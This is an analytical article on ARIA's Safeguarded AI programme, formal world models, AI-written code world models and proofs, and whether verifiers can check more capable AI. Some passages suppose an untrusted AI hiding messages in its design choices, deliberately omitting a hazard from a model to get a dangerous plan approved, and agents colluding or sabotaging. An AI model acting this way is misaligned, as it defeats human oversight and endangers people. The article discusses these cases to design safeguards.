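ARIA is relying on the mathematics of category theory, which studies objects and the ways they can be connected. By June 2026, ARIA listed 22 projects on the theory. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025), by one of the researchers, describes a related tool called CatColab, meant to let anyone contribute knowledge to a shared model in ordinary language, as a flowchart or in a more technical form. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA compares its most ambitious goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. That model requires data to be in tables but lets a hospital or a bank decide what the tables contain.

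A meta-ontology addresses only part of Sutton's argument. It can represent the effect of a lockdown on the grid only if someone already knows about that effect and connects the two models. The plan depended on AI systems to help discover such effects by extracting equations from scientific papers, proposing models that fit measurements, and suggesting missing connections. In the first thesis, Dalrymple expected this work to reach levels 2 to 4 on the scale of world models.

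### What ARIA planned to demonstrate

ARIA divided the programme into three areas, each meant to refute a claim that sceptics make.

| Area in 2024 | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. | Experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications. | continuing, with more money |
| Machine learning | Provably safe systems cannot compete. | A learned controller with proved safety limits outperforms controllers without them. | cancelled |
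| Applications | Nobody would use such systems. | An organisation uses one in its normal operations. | redirected to cybersecurity |

The machine-learning demonstration would have tested the objection directly, and a controller with a vacuous guarantee would have failed it. ARIA wanted the controller to run a complex system in simulation and outperform controllers without proven guarantees, both in normal conditions and when something went wrong.

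ARIA also chose its applications to avoid the hardest kinds of modelling. It wanted systems whose workings scientists already broadly agree on, and which they can measure and predict without knowing the starting state in extreme detail. The remaining difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". These criteria exclude much of what makes people and economies hard to model, although ARIA's list of possible applications included weather prediction, which is very sensitive to the starting state.

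Several teams began work on physical systems. One project, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Great Britain's power grid (University of Oxford, 2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

### Cancelling the machine-learning team

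ARIA intended to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning area, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It had already paid several teams to prepare full proposals.

In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", Dalrymple quickly agreed.

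This is very close to the situation Sutton describes, because general methods were improving too fast for the specialised project to pay off. ARIA reached that conclusion before it had awarded the £18 million. But it based the decision on Dalrymple's forecast and on trends in general models' performance, because it had not yet chosen a specialised team whose results it could compare with those of general models.

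The money went to the tools instead. Dalrymple wanted them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical control systems. The tools are to be open source, and he hoped that AI companies would train their models on them. A program can sometimes pass a set of tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

General learning therefore replaced ARIA's planned method of producing formal models and proofs, but the programme still needs the models and proofs themselves. The cancelled team was also supposed to use learning, so its cancellation is no evidence that formal models cannot work.

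### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA also dropped its planned second call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, while letting existing physical projects run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer AI through a gatekeeper instead of giving users direct access to a general model. This would reduce the danger only if powerful AI were hard to get without one. According to ARIA, AI progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk models might not become openly available. A verified program can resist attacks from any AI system, provided its assumptions hold, whereas a gatekeeper on one company's system can't stop an attacker who uses another.

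In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. It plans to turn to physical control systems and scientific models later, as the tools mature.

Dalrymple's example of a useful first product was a verified firewall. Many power grids and water systems that once communicated over dedicated wires now use the internet, which exposes them to attack. To prove that a firewall blocks every message without a valid key, engineers need a model of the software, the processor and the attacker's abilities. They don't need to know how the grid would respond to a forged command, as long as the firewall blocks it, so the proof requires much less knowledge of the world than a model of the grid would.

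By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code used by millions of Android devices. Under its current call, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and has a separate group attack each verified system. The attackers can look for ways around the proof's assumptions, which the proof cannot test. In HACMS, an earlier project of the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks, even aboard a crewed helicopter.

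The pivot therefore applied the bitter lesson to ARIA's own machine learning and retreated, at least for now, from physical world models. HASH writes that the new thesis "stepped back" from using machine learning to build world models, a question the company still considers important and is funding itself. ARIA gave up the larger demonstrations before they could succeed or fail, because cybersecurity was more urgent and results there would come faster. It did not report that physical models had failed.

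ARIA has also lowered its ambitions for some scientific models. The 2026 thesis suggests that in fields where causes are uncertain, such as climate science, epidemiology and macroeconomics, the verifier may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could find the conflict if the epidemic model had 60 percent of people staying at home and the grid model assumed 20 percent, but it would miss the error if both wrongly used 20 percent. Such checks could make scientific models easier to audit, but they would not guarantee that an action was safe in the real world.

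### Unfinished theory and an early database

The main theoretical result is supposed to be a definition of the modelling languages. Dalrymple said in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that it would run to hundreds of pages and appear in September. On 24 September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an "intended output". By then, ARIA had marked at least seven of the theory projects as closed.

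Dalrymple also described Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them together. It would be able to import proofs from Lean, a widely used proof checker. He said Kolm's code was on GitHub but at a very early stage, and that the programme did not yet have a world-modelling tool anyone could try. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027.

In the 2026 thesis, ARIA says existing proof software is inadequate because it was designed for people working with text files, while ARIA expects many AI agents to work at once. Each agent would try out a line of proof in its own copy of the database, then merge the result with the others' work. The database would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, without having to recheck everything else.

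HASH has already released a related tool called Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets. These are diagrams of processes that happen in parallel, such as several deliveries arriving at one warehouse. Petrinaut can help people write and inspect models, but simulating a supply chain does not prove that it is safe.

### Models that answer questions about proof

In the July interview, Dalrymple said that people often misunderstand what he means by a world model. He wants a model that can settle questions such as whether the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is provably below 1 percent, rather than a simulator that shows how events will unfold.

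An AI could build such proofs for large systems by assume-guarantee reasoning. It would prove that one part of a system behaves well as long as the neighbouring parts stay within certain limits, then prove that they do. For example, a proof about the power grid might assume that demand never falls below 25 gigawatts, and a separate proof about households would have to show that this holds.

The assumptions at the bottom of each proof would be scientific statements that people can read. The proof itself could be far too complicated for anyone to follow and could include neural networks, provided that it also bounded their errors. Suppose hot water cools in a room at 20 degrees according to

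T′ = −0.1 × (T − 20)

where T is the temperature and T′ is its change per minute. A neural network N(t) predicts the temperature at each time t and has the right starting value. If a verifier proves that

|N′ + 0.1 × (N − 20)| ≤ 0.05 at every time t

then the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 degrees. Nobody has to understand how the network works.

This check works well because errors in the example shrink as the water cools. Small errors can grow in other systems, such as fluids governed by the Navier-Stokes equations, which Dalrymple mentions. If errors in the example grew at 10 percent a minute instead of shrinking at that rate, the same check would allow an error of about 200 degrees after an hour. A network can therefore satisfy an equation almost perfectly and still have an error bound too wide to use.

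Dalrymple is optimistic mainly because good scientific theories tend to be simple, even when the best engineering designs are not. A computer chip has billions of parts, but the physics needed to analyse it is much simpler. He thinks scientists already have essentially the right theories for infrastructure such as power grids, aircraft and drug factories.

Much can be missing even when the basic theory is known, as with ANYmal's motors. Dalrymple's method would require a proven bound on the errors of the network that predicted the motors' torque, but there was no trusted equation to compare the network with. Engineers could instead allow for a wide range of possible torques, though the resulting guarantee might be vacuous.

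### The audit and the share of GDP

Dalrymple expects the audit of the scientific assumptions to take many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, even with help from AI. He did not say how long they would need. If they spent a year on it, at Cyc's average cost of $100,000 per person-year, the audit would cost $500 million with 5,000 scientists or $10 billion with 100,000. The higher figure is twice the construction cost of the Large Hadron Collider, and Dalrymple had earlier expected his whole plan to cost less than building the collider.

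Dalrymple also estimated that 5 to 12 percent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so exactly that each has only one correct solution. He had in mind an untrusted superintelligent AI system locked in a secure computer. If it could choose among many acceptable designs for a protective mask, it might hide a message in its choice. People would therefore rank perhaps 50 criteria, starting with cost, weight and filtering, followed by tie-breakers such as the smoothest shape. The system would have to prove that its design was the only best one, so it could only give the answer or withhold it.

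Dalrymple gave no calculation for this estimate, and he acknowledged that unrestricted AI could do a far larger share. The estimate also doesn't measure how much work formal world models could make safer. The check on ACAS X accepted any advisory that kept the aircraft apart, and a power-grid controller could likewise choose among many safe schedules. If people are willing to let an AI system choose among safe options, formal models could cover more of the economy than Dalrymple's figure suggests.

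## Formal models written by AI systems

An AI system could write a formal model as a program that people can read and a verifier can use. In that case, the growth in learning and search that Sutton describes would improve formal models instead of displacing them. The objection's conclusion would then not follow, even if all its premises were true.

### Writing a program and repairing it

Researchers call such a program a code world model. In this approach, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a language model writes the code, and the code then predicts what happens. The usual method has these steps:

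1. Record some transitions. Each one consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Ask a language model for a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action.
3. Run the program on the recorded transitions and compare its predictions with what happened.
4. Show the language model some of the failures and ask it to correct the code.
5. Keep the earlier drafts, and choose which one to revise next. The search favours drafts that pass many tests and drafts that it has seldom revised.
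6. Stop when a draft reproduces every transition or the budget runs out.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. A recording might show the player in column 3 and a box in column 4, and then, after the player moves right, the player in column 4 and the box in column 5. A first draft of the world model that moves only the player gets this transition wrong, so the language model adds a rule for pushing boxes. A later recording, in which the box is against a wall and nothing moves, requires another correction.

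Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, used this method with GPT-4. Their agent started with only the goal "win the game", wrote a working model of Sokoban from its first 50 actions, and used a conventional planner to choose its moves. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the model cost about $15 in language-model output, and playing further levels cost nothing more. GPT-4 had certainly read about Sokoban in training, but a language model that picked the moves directly solved only about 15 percent of basic levels. Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned that rule too.

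Besides fitting the data, a WorldCoder program has to be optimistic, meaning that it must imply that the agent can reach its goal. This makes the agent go and try things. Tang and colleagues prove that, if some program of the kind they search can describe the world exactly, the agent reaches its goal within

D × (K + 1) actions

where D is the longest distance between any two states, counted in actions along the shortest route. K is the largest number of observations that are independent, in the sense that a program could fit all the others and still get any one of them wrong. With D = 20 and K = 9, the agent needs at most 200 actions. The theorem limits how long the agent takes to succeed. It does not limit what the agent breaks on the way, since the agent finds out that its program is wrong by acting on it.

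### Four thousand lines for one video game

WorldCoder assumes a world without chance, and it looks for one program that explains everything. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that finding a single program is hopeless even for Atari games. Their system has a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". It combines their predictions by the formula

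p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

where each p is one program's probability and each θ is a weight fitted to the data. Suppose one program gives an 80 percent chance that the player moves left and 20 percent that the player stays put. Another, about walls, gives 10 and 90 percent. If the weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162, so the combined model gives a 95 percent chance that the player stays put. The system deletes programs whose weights fall close to zero.

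Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must cross a room full of hazards to get a key. The system saw less than a minute of play and then practised for at most 3,000 steps.

| Agent | Pong (−21 to 21) | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21 | 0 |
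| Deep reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17 | 0 |

With little data, the AI-written programs did best, but with 20 million steps a neural network was far better at Pong, as Sutton would expect. In Montezuma's Revenge, only PoE-World got the key, and it also did so in a rearranged version of the room. PoE-World's model of the game had more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, and it let the player fly and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

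The longer model still predicted the whole next state correctly on only 31 percent of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge. It also relied on a separate program to list the objects in each frame. The researchers had to adapt that program by hand for each game, so people had already solved the problem of defining objects such as a skull.

### Ten games against Gemini

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and recordings of five random games of each. They had invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have seen code for them. Gemini wrote the rules as a program, and a tree search used the program to choose moves. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly from the same information.

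| Game | Won | Lost | Drawn | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 | 118 | 14 | 16 |

A player forfeited by failing to make a legal move, and the arena did not tell players which moves were legal. The results for backgammon and chess therefore show mainly that Gemini could write down the rules more reliably than it could follow them. The connect four results are better evidence of stronger play. In four of the five games without hidden information, the agent also played about as well as an opponent that planned with the real rules, but in backgammon it lost more than 90 percent of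 its games to that opponent. A code world model lists the legal moves explicitly, unlike MuZero's learned rules. Gemini's results illustrate this advantage, which still holds although Gemini is no longer a leading model.

Games with hidden information are harder to model. In a card game, for example, the program also needs a function that guesses the opponent's cards. Lehrach and colleagues test this function by replaying the game with the guessed cards and checking whether the player would have seen the same things. The test shows whether a guess is possible, but not how likely it is. In the strictest version of the experiment, the recorded games never revealed the hidden cards or offers, even afterwards. Under those conditions, the function for a bargaining game passed every test on the recorded games but only 67 percent of tests on new games.

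The method failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 attempts at repair, the program still got roughly a quarter of transitions wrong. The agent forfeited 94 percent of its games against an opponent that planned with the real rules.

In 2026, researchers began to combine such programs with learned video models. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state and rules of a scene in a program, and a video model turns the state into pictures. An engineer could in principle read or change a rule, which is impossible in a simulator like DreamDojo, but nobody can verify the network that produces the pictures.

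### Programs that forecast epidemics

Google applied a similar search to science in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), replacing the pass-or-fail tests with a score, such as forecast accuracy. A language model rewrites the program, and a tree search decides which version to develop further. The system did best when it explored and combined research ideas from outside sources. It wrote expert-level software for tasks as different as analysing geographical data and predicting the activity of neurons in zebrafish. Its programs for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ensemble, a combination of many teams' forecasts.

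Comparisons on past epidemics can make a new program look better than it is. One reason, the subject of *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026), is that health agencies later correct their figures. If hospitals reported 900 admissions one Monday and raised the figure to 1,000 a week later, a program tested on the corrected file has information that nobody had on that Monday.

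Large-scale search produced these readable programs, so they are good evidence that Sutton's methods can write scientific software. They are weaker evidence for safety models, because the search rewards accurate forecasts, and Lucas's critique applies to epidemic models as much as to economic ones.

### The falling cost of formal proof

A guarantee needs a proof as well as a model, and proofs now take much less work to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected this work to take years. Dozens of AI agents, following a published proof and occasional instructions from one researcher, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents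 succeeded once they worked from a shared graph of which statements still needed proof.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents had no such platform and no researcher directing them, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

The largest project so far covers the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to put it into Lean.

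| Theorem | Who did the work | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September 2026 | dozens of agents, one researcher | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat, November 2026 | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | dozens of agents, Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

According to 韩 (2026), in the news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of that classification, took 15 people six years to formalise before AI. The report describes an AI workflow, built mainly at Tsinghua University, that proved this theorem and three others in seven months.

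The first Fermat proof took about 6 billion output tokens, and the second took about a third of that. At the price of $40 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the proofs would cost roughly $240,000 and $80,000, not counting the text that the agents read. Building and proving the small seL4 kernel again by hand would cost about $1.1 million, by its developers' estimate. The tasks are too different to compare closely, since the agents had a published proof to follow and there would be none for a new control system. But most of the effort on seL4 went into proof, which AI has made cheaper.

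### A small checker and a short statement

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step of a 43-million-line proof written by AI agents. The kernel is a small program, written by people, that applies a fixed set of rules. If a proof contains "A" and "if A then B", the kernel accepts a step that concludes "B" from them and rejects one that concludes "C". Nobody has read the whole proof, and nobody needs to, because the kernel accepts only valid steps even if the agents guess, make mistakes or try to cheat.

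This division of labour resembles the safety layer in a self-driving car, where a simple checker monitors a complicated planner. It is also consistent with both sides of the dispute, because learning and search do the part that benefits from scale, and the hand-written part stays small since it contains only the rules of logic.

People still have to check that the agents proved the intended statement. Anthropic used another program to confirm that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics written in Lean. That statement fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check, because its statement depends on definitions of all the groups in the list. If someone defined one of the families so loosely that it included every group, the theorem would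 be trivial and Lean would accept the proof.

For a safety proof, the statement would be

for every course of events that model M allows under policy π, specification S holds.

The agents can write a proof of any length, but M and S are part of the statement being proved, so if M has 4,000 lines, people have to be satisfied with all 4,000. The kernel can't help with this, because it checks only what follows from M, not whether M describes the world accurately.

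The kernel cannot even reject a model that contradicts itself. Suppose M contains two assumptions about a power grid, that demand never falls below 25 gigawatts and that it is always below 24. No course of events satisfies both, so any specification holds "for every course of events that M allows", and the proof is valid. Asking the agents to exhibit one course of events that M allows would expose this particular fault.

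### A program that is right 10,000 times

A model can also agree with every observation and still be wrong. Suppose a pump fills a reservoir, and the old controller always stopped it at 80 centimetres. The log covers 10,000 minutes. With the pump on, the water rose by 5 centimetres a minute, with the pump off it fell by 2, and the switch room next door was always dry. A language model writes this program:

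- If the pump is on, add 5 to the level. If it is off, subtract 2.
- The switch room stays dry.

The program reproduces all 10,000 transitions, but it omits the reservoir's overflow pipe, which sits at 90 centimetres and leads into the switch room. A new controller would fill the reservoir to 95 centimetres to keep more water in reserve. The specification requires the switch room to stay dry, and the verifier immediately proves that it will, because nothing in the program can make the room wet.

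A second program, with the extra line "above 90, the room floods", fits the log as well as the first. More data from the old controller would not help to choose between them, since it never filled the reservoir above 90. If the goal were a full reservoir and a dry room, WorldCoder's optimism would make the choice worse by favouring the first program, because only that one makes the goal reachable. This is acceptable for an agent learning a game, because it can discover the mistake and try again.

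A cautious verifier could instead require the controller to be safe under every program that fits the log, but then no controller would pass. One such program floods the room at 81 centimetres, and another floods it on the 10,001st minute whatever the controller does. The verifier needs information from outside the log to rule programs out, and here the building plans could provide it. An AI system might well read the plans and add the missing line, but it would then be using knowledge that an engineer had already written down.

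### Rare rules

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much a missing rule can hurt a planner in a board game. He added a rule that decides a game by the pieces left when time runs out. The rule decided only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A code world model written without it reproduced every sampled transition and was more than 98 percent accurate even on the positions that the planner examined. A planner using this model still won only 40.4 percent of 4,800 games against an opponent that planned with the real rules, compared with 49.5 percent for a planner using a correct model.

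If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that a test with N random games never meets it is

(1 − r)^N

and the expected harm is this chance multiplied by the cost of not knowing the rule.

| How often the rule comes up | Games in the test | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5 | 88% |
| 2.5% | 100 | 8% |
| 2.5% | 200 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The last row is closest to a safety problem, where the events that matter are rare and missing one is much worse than losing a game.

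Aguilar Martín designed the rule to cause trouble, and he found no such gap in small games whose rules he gave in full. But when he gave the language models recordings in which the missing rule had taken effect, they still did not infer it. He concludes that they translate rules they have been told and don't infer new ones. That seems too general, since WorldCoder worked out its blocked teleporters from experience. Still, his result suggests that code world models are so far most reliable where people already know the rules. This is awkward for premise 2, because in open-ended domains the difficulty is finding the missing rules.

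Better tests help to expose faults. In another game, a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed 8,156 checks and then lost every game it was used in. The test had used 2,000 random games, and replacing one of them with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault. So a model should be tested on the situations that a capable policy will seek out. Testers can do this in a game because they can check any position against the real rules, but for the reservoir they would have to raise the water above 90 centimetres and see what happened.

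### Auditing the model

The remaining safeguard is human review, which ARIA plans for its AI-written models. If an expert can check 200 lines an hour, a 4,000-line model takes 20 hours and a million-line model takes two and a half years of full-time work. Anyone who knows Montezuma's Revenge would recognize a rule for firing bullets as an error, but a missing rule is much harder to notice because the reviewer has no line to check.

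Mathematics provides some evidence of how well experts review long arguments. Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published classification, besides many misprints. One published argument, for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, was so flawed that the agents had to prove the theorem another way. Specialists had read and relied on this work for decades. About one problem per 440 pages is impressive for human work, but a single omission, such as a missing overflow pipe, can be enough to flood a room. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors experts find in world models written by AI.

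Those mathematicians were also trying to be right. An AI system trying to get a dangerous plan approved could leave out the overflow pipe on purpose, and the omission would look exactly like an honest oversight. Other AI agents could review the model, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of the company's own agents.

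It would be safer to have several unrelated AI systems write models separately and then search for situations where their predictions differ. People would need to check only the disagreements, which could be a few dozen lines instead of thousands. If each of five systems had an independent 10 percent chance of omitting the pipe, the chance of all five omitting it would be 1 in 100,000. But if they all worked from the same log and the pipe was missing from the plans, they would probably all predict that the room stays dry.

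## Whether the lesson covers evidence of safety or only performance

Sutton's examples all compare systems by how well they play or predict, so they leave open whether his lesson also applies to a model that only has to catch dangerous plans. An engineer who checks such a model of a reservoir for a missing overflow pipe, for instance, does not have to predict the water level better than the AI system that runs the pump.

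| Case | Yardstick | Did an exact model exist? | Use of the model | Who paid for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | share of images mislabelled | no | acting | nobody |
| Chess and Go | games won | yes | acting, with the rules as referee | nobody |
| Walking robots | errors in speed, effort | for the body, not the motors | training a policy to act | nobody |
| Weather | forecast error | equations yes, clouds no | forecasting | people who prepare for storms that miss |
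| Choices and economies | forecast error | no | forecasting | nobody |
| ACAS X | separation in every table entry | nearly, for two aircraft | checking | pilots, through needless advisories |
| RSS | collisions the car causes | for braking, not for drivers | checking | passengers and traffic, through longer gaps |
| seL4 | match between code and specification | yes, for the code | checking | developers, who repair the proof |

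When people used models to act or forecast, they judged them by average performance, and learned models usually matched or beat hand-written ones if they had enough data. A model can do well on average despite rare mistakes. For example, a small MuZero model could put a stone on an occupied point and still judge correctly who was winning. When people used models to check, they wanted a limit to hold in every case the model covered, and they have mostly continued to use hand-written models for this. Waymo's validation layer is partly learned, but the published evidence for it is a crash record rather than a proof.

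This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the systems that people checked successfully were also the easiest to model. They involved two aircraft, two cars or about 10,000 lines of code. Nobody has yet checked an open-ended system, such as a household robot or a chatbot, against a hand-written model of its surroundings. So hand-written models may have stayed in use because they are well suited to checking, or only because the domains were simple.

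### Prediction and assurance

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, separates prediction, which estimates what will happen next, from assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. Assurance has to cover cases where sensors degrade or an assumption fails. In Zou's example, a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but an engineer needs to know how safety would change if visibility got worse.

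A model can predict accurately without providing good evidence of safety. Suppose human drivers slow down in fog and therefore crash no more often than on clear days. A model trained on their records would correctly predict the same crash rate in fog. But that rate depends on drivers slowing down, so, as in the Lucas critique, it would be a mistake to conclude that fog is harmless to a self-driving car that keeps its speed.

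But some evidence of safety is itself a prediction. Waymo's crash rate estimates how often its cars will crash, and more data improve the estimate. A learned simulator that ranks robot policies correctly also provides useful evidence. Sutton's lesson probably holds for this kind of evidence, but it applies much less to evidence about limits. Even if a network predicts the typical rise in a water tank's temperature very accurately, its predictions don't establish the largest possible rise.

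Physics can sometimes set that limit without any data from the tank. A 7-kilowatt heater cannot warm 50 litres of water by more than about 2 degrees a minute, because it doesn't supply enough energy. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a historical example of theory improving safety. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Better materials probably helped too.

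*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a type of formal model designed for assurance. The model describes the external and internal conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that people can interpret and machines can verify. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, one such condition might be that its cameras can see at least 15 metres ahead. This condition does not depend on predicting where the next pedestrian will go.

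### How much a checker has to know

Premise 3 of the objection is that a checker with a worse model of the world than the system it checks cannot tell safe plans from unsafe ones. The most direct argument about this premise took place in a 2024 forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

A sceptic there thought it "very likely to be totally unworkable" to write a readable world model that predicts as well as the AI system, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The sceptic argued that making the model cautious would not help much, because a model that cannot distinguish exploits from safe code would block all code. The sceptic also doubted the proofs, since it is hard to prove anything about a model that takes too much computation even to run.

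A defender of the framework replied that the world model does not have to match the AI system, because it only has to predict the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for outputs the system might produce. The sceptic answered that those variables can depend on almost anything else in the world, so predicting them may be just as hard as predicting everything. The sceptic compared this to asking a language model to predict scientific papers only in lower-case letters, which would be no easier because predicting the papers would still require understanding the science.

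The defender then listed existing proofs that need little knowledge of the world. Given some assumptions, cryptographers can prove, without predicting what a protocol's users will do, that nobody can break it. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within fixed limits on time and memory, whatever its input. Engineers can show, without modelling the climate, that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude. The defender thought that some specifications for AI would be similar, such as that a system never copies itself to an external computer or never tampers with a certain sensor.

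The sceptic accepted that such checks improve safety but wanted a case in which conventional tools fail and a specially built world model succeeds. The sceptic thought a model only as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not be enough, even if people could read it. The defender agreed that GPT-3's abilities were too shallow and suggested a detailed model of the human body. A verifier might use it to prove that a chemical is harmless to swallow, even if the AI system that designed the chemical knew many things the model left out. The defender conceded that no such model exists.

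Each of them is right about some specifications.

| Specification | What the model has to cover | Whose argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops within a second. | the program and the processor | the defender's |
| The system sends data only through one channel. | its software, its hardware and every other way out | the defender's, if engineers control the hardware |
| The program triggers no flaw in any server it contacts. | the software on all those servers | the sceptic's |
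| The advice harms no reader. | the readers and what they do with it | the sceptic's |
| The drug poisons nobody. | human biology | unsettled |

The defender's argument works when engineers can draw a boundary around the system and the specification concerns what crosses it, while the sceptic's works when harm happens further away, through things nobody has listed. A narrow specification therefore makes the model smaller but protects against less. For example, a system that uses only its approved channel can still send harmful advice through it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale where level 3 means hand-written limits on a few tractable properties and level 7 means a complete statement of everything people might want. Premise 3 becomes more plausible towards the top of that scale.

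The check on ACAS X supports the defender on one point, since it used a crude model of two aircraft to find bad advice from a far more elaborate system. It doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because the researchers used established methods on a problem engineers already understood.

### Accepting some safe plans

The step in Premise 3 from "cannot tell all safe plans from unsafe ones" to "must accept or reject everything" is also too quick. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 10 contain an exploit. A checker recognises 300 programs as harmless because they only read one file, do some arithmetic and write the result to another file. It rejects the other 700, including 690 safe ones. The user still gets 300 programs and no exploits. The checker would be useless only if hardly any useful programs belonged to a group it can recognise as safe.

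An AI system can also adapt its work to the checker. Training that penalises programs the checker can't approve can push the system to write simpler ones. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, would go further and require the system to supply a proof with every design. The checker would then only have to check the proof, as Lean's kernel does, instead of finding one itself.

The sceptic could reply that even the file of results might exploit a flaw in whatever program opens it. Engineers would then have to add that program to the model, and perhaps the next one too. They can avoid extending the model further by proving that the receiving program handles every possible file safely. The proof concerns only that program and does not require predicting what attackers will invent. But nobody can give a similar proof if the next recipient is a person.

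In the same discussion, the sceptic wondered how a verifier could ever approve anything if it has to allow for a million different models of the world. The defender gave the example of a building chosen at random. Any particular floor plan may have a chance below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, a verifier can rely on facts that the candidate models share and leave the rest open. This works only if the specification depends on those shared facts alone. Even then, near certainty may not be enough if the rare exception is what causes an accident.

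### Moving the problem into the model

Nora Ammann defends the framework on similar grounds, since a sound model can leave most quantities unspecified and still support a guarantee. She reads the bitter lesson as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and for methods that scale, such as learning and search. AI systems would use those methods to help write the models and find the proofs.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test software on randomised inputs, and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objects that a world model does not solve the safety problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, in which they list what they fear and ask why it would or wouldn't happen.

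He is right that the problem moves, but the new problem can be easier. Whether ACAS X gave safe advice in hundreds of billions of situations came to depend partly on whether pilots respond within a few seconds, which airlines can measure in simulators and flight records. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmless would depend on whether a model allows for everything readers might do with that advice, which is no easier to establish than the original question.

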